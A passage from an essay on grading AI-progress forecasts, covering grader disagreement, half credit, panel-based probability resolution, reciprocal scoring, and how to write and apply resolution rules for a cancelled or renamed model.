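Edison was the most open about choosing a reading. Aschenbrenner had expected open-source AI to fall behind as companies guarded their methods, but Edison estimated that by mid-2026 the best open models were only three to six months behind. The prediction holds if it meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary. Edison rejected that reading as a retreat available in hindsight and graded the prediction as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it. Edison also said that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the verdict. But before publishing the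 scorecard, Edison had wondered in a comment on Harris's post whether "wrong" was too strong.

The graders' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Edison had read Harris's evaluation and both relied on Claude for much of the research, so they could easily share mistakes. Aschenbrenner expected some progress from more computing power and some from "unhobbling," meaning improvements such as letting a model reason for longer. AGI Friday asked whether he was right if the predicted jump arrives entirely through unhobbling, and none of the graders settled that question.

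Graders can even disagree about how many predictions a text contains. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* lists 33 in an earlier AI scenario. A language model given the same text listed 29, and the paper accepts 23 of those, including two missing from its own list. About 21 of the 35 accepted predictions are therefore on both lists. Two graders could agree on all 21 and still publish different success rates.

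### Half credit

A scorer can avoid some hard choices by allowing a grade between right and wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions a year and grades them the following year as hits, partials or misses. Of its 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses (State of AI Report, 2026). Its success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

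| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partials count as 0 | As half | As 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The 2025 predictions look terrible under the first rule but slightly better than the earlier predictions under the last rule. Half of them were partly correct, so that year's record mostly reflects how the authors treat near misses.

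A prediction gets a partial if it was right about the direction but failed a specific condition. One example in the grading rules is "the right trend through the wrong actor," which describes a forecast about Model N when a rival's model passes instead. But the right trend with the wrong protagonist is also listed as a common cause of misses, with a prediction about Apple as the clearest case. A forecaster who named the wrong company therefore can't be sure whether to expect a partial or a miss.

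The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat the partial grades "with appropriate suspicion." It guards against the worst abuses by publishing a reason for each verdict and never editing the original wording. It is also strict about dates. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It marked this prediction as a miss in 2019 and did not change the grade, even though chips were at the center of US export controls by 2022.

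### Resolving to a probability

Half credit treats every near miss alike, even if Model N almost certainly would have passed. A panel can instead estimate the chance that it would have passed, and the scorer can use that estimate as the outcome. If the panel's estimate is v and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

v(1 − p)² + (1 − v)p².

Suppose the developer canceled Model N but leaked test results, and the panel thinks the model had a 60% chance of passing. The 80% forecast scores 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would score, because the panel was much less confident than the forecaster.

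The panelists will probably disagree. If their estimates are 30%, 60% and 90%, the forecast would score 0.46, 0.28 or 0.10, depending on whose estimate the scorer uses. The average of the three scores is 0.28, the same as the score from the average estimate, so the scorer doesn't have to choose between the panelists. Publishing all three scores also shows readers how uncertain the 0.28 is.

The proxy scoring rules described earlier would count only the squared gap between the forecast and the panel's estimate, (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. The formula above adds v(1 − v), which is 0.24 here, for a total of 0.28. Every forecaster on the question gets the same extra 0.24, so both methods rank them in the same order. But a score of 0.04 makes the forecast look as good as an 80% forecast that came true, so the scorer should use the full 0.28 in a record that also contains ordinary questions.

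Forecasters who know about this rule will adjust to it, as they would with a proxy model. Someone who expects the panel to say 60% after a cancellation should answer 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 72%.

The method depends on the panel having evidence about the model. Meta published scores for Behemoth, so a panel could reasonably estimate how the finished model would have done. For Claude 3.5 Opus, the panel would have two conflicting press accounts and no scores. Panelists who know nothing tend to say about 50%, which gives an 80% forecast a score of 0.34 and penalizes the forecaster for the panel's ignorance. Voiding the forecast would be fairer.

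### Scoring forecasters against another group

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that needs no outcome and no panel. The organizer divides forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and gives larger prizes for closer predictions. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

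Each group would estimate the chance that Model N passes if the developer releases it. The organizer could score those estimates at once, and a cancellation would make no difference.

A forecaster's incentive depends on what they expect the other group to answer. Suppose a forecaster gives weight a to the truth and weight b to the prize. If their honest estimate is t, the answer they expect from the other group is m, and both errors are squared, the best report is (at + bm)/(a + b). When the forecaster expects the other group to reach the same estimate, t equals m and the best report is the honest one. But if the forecaster thinks Model N has a 40% chance, expects an overexcited group to say 70%, and weights the truth and the prize equally, the best report is 55%.

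Karger and colleagues first tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers told one group that prizes would depend on accuracy, and another that they would depend on matching a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. A control group received no reward for accuracy.

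On the main measure, where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 with ordinary scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. (The researchers measured errors relative to the control group's average, which is why the figures are negative.) On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring, at −0.51 compared with −0.61.

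This is encouraging, but it isn't quite a test of the proposal. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters, not split into two groups predicting each other. They may have regarded the superforecasters as the best available guide to the truth. The paper reviews more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

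The second experiment was more realistic. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save that year. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, although they had not communicated. But their forecasts of total US deaths, which people could check, were far too low in both years. The median forecast across both teams was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, while the reported figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and just under 317,000 for 2021 by late September.

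Afterward, 12 of the 19 who completed a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by an average of about 15%.

Rewarding agreement is a particular problem for unreleased AI models, because the most valuable information is often private. Someone who has heard that Model N failed its internal tests scores better by ignoring this if the other group hasn't heard it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This works for an obscure article, but a company secret may have no chance of reaching anyone in the other group.

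Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the paper, describes another way forecasters could agree on a bad answer. If a tournament includes many poor forecasters, the good ones will correctly predict the poor answers and report those. The post is enthusiastic about the method overall, but expresses doubt that the public would trust it as readily as a prediction market.

A later tournament on existential risk also asked people to predict each other's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters who did this best put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and those who did it worst put it at 7%. The people with the lower estimates may have understood the arguments better, or people whose views are close to the group's may find the group easier to predict, which would not be evidence about the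 risk of extinction.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* presents measures such as reciprocal scoring as a supplement to scores based on outcomes. They should have the same role here. A tournament could use reciprocal scoring to encourage careful work on models that may never be released. But it is a poor way to settle an old forecast, because it rewards predicting other people's opinions, and the forecaster was trying to predict a model.

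### A question for Model N

A question's author can settle most of these disputes in a few lines. Here is a version for Model N:

> If the developer releases Model N by December 31, will it pass the threshold by then? "Model N" means the system the developer announced on March 1, whatever name it has at release. If the developer never says which release that is, the first model it releases as "Model N" counts. No other model counts, including predecessors, smaller versions, later models and rivals' models. The model must be open to the public by 23:59 UTC on December 31. A test with invited users is not a release, but a release still counts if the developer later withdraws the model. The model gets one attempt per problem, and a refusal is a failure. The score comes from the independent tester named here. If the tester has published nothing by January 31, the developer's own score for a test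 completed by December 31 counts. A council of the three people named here annuls the question if there is no qualifying release or no score from either source, whatever the reason. Council members may not forecast on the question. They settle anything these rules leave open and publish their reasons, but they may clarify the rules only before anyone has published a score for the model.

A forecaster answering this question honestly would say 80%, provided they think a renamed Model N would be just as likely to pass. Accepting a new name also means that fewer forecasts are annulled. In the earlier example, where half of the missing Model Ns reappear under another name, the chance that a forecast is scored rises from 60% to 80%.

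The order in the first rule matters when a system is released under a different name than expected. If the question had been about Orion, the OpenAI model that people expected to be called GPT-5, the first rule would select GPT-4.5. An author who cares more about the product called GPT-5 should reverse the order. Either order is fine if forecasters can see it beforehand.

The author should also ask other people to look for gaps before the question opens. Gil reports that Polymarket has paid bounties of hundreds of dollars for finding flaws in its criteria. For AI questions, it also helps to test the rules on past cases. Under these rules, a 2024 question about Claude 3.5 Opus would end in annulment, and so would one about GPT-6.1 Astra, even though the two models were withheld for very different reasons.

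### When nobody wrote the rules

Most old forecasts have no such rules, and a scorer who adds them now will know whom they would help. The most honest course is to publish the score under every reading that the wording and the forecaster's reasons can support.

The enthusiast and the skeptic from earlier forecast "Model N will pass the threshold by December 31" at 80% and 20%, where the threshold is a score of 70%. The developer cancels Model N and instead releases a smaller model, which scores 57%. A rival's model passes in November, and the developer's next large model passes in March. A panel estimates a 60% chance that Model N would have passed. The enthusiast had also explained how much ability a given amount of computing power should produce, as in the previous section.

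| Reading | What the scorer finds | Enthusiast (80%) | Skeptic (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void, because both took release for granted | Model N never came out | No score | No score |
| Literal wording | Model N did not pass | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Best model from any developer | A rival's model passed | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Best model from the same developer | The smaller model failed | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Proxy models, if they settle the matter | The weaker one failed and the stronger one passed, so they don't | No score | No score |
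| Panel's estimate | 60% chance of a pass | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Claimed relationship | The smaller model did about as well as its computing power implied | 0.04 | Made no such claim |

The enthusiast's score ranges from 0.04 to 0.64 depending on the reading, and so does the ranking of the two forecasters. Averaging the scores would not help, because the average depends on how many readings the scorer thought of and matches none of them. A scorer who needs a single figure should choose the reading based on evidence that existed before the deadline, such as the reasons each forecaster gave, and explain the choice beside the score. If both forecasters were answering the same question, the same reading has to apply to both.

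The choice of reading often won't matter. If the rival's model had also failed and the panel had put the chance of a pass at 30%, the skeptic would have won under every reading that compares the two. A scorer can check a whole record the same way, by ranking the forecasters once with forecasts about canceled models voided, once with those models counted as No, and once with the best available model in their place. If the same person comes first each time, the scorer doesn't need to settle what each forecast meant.
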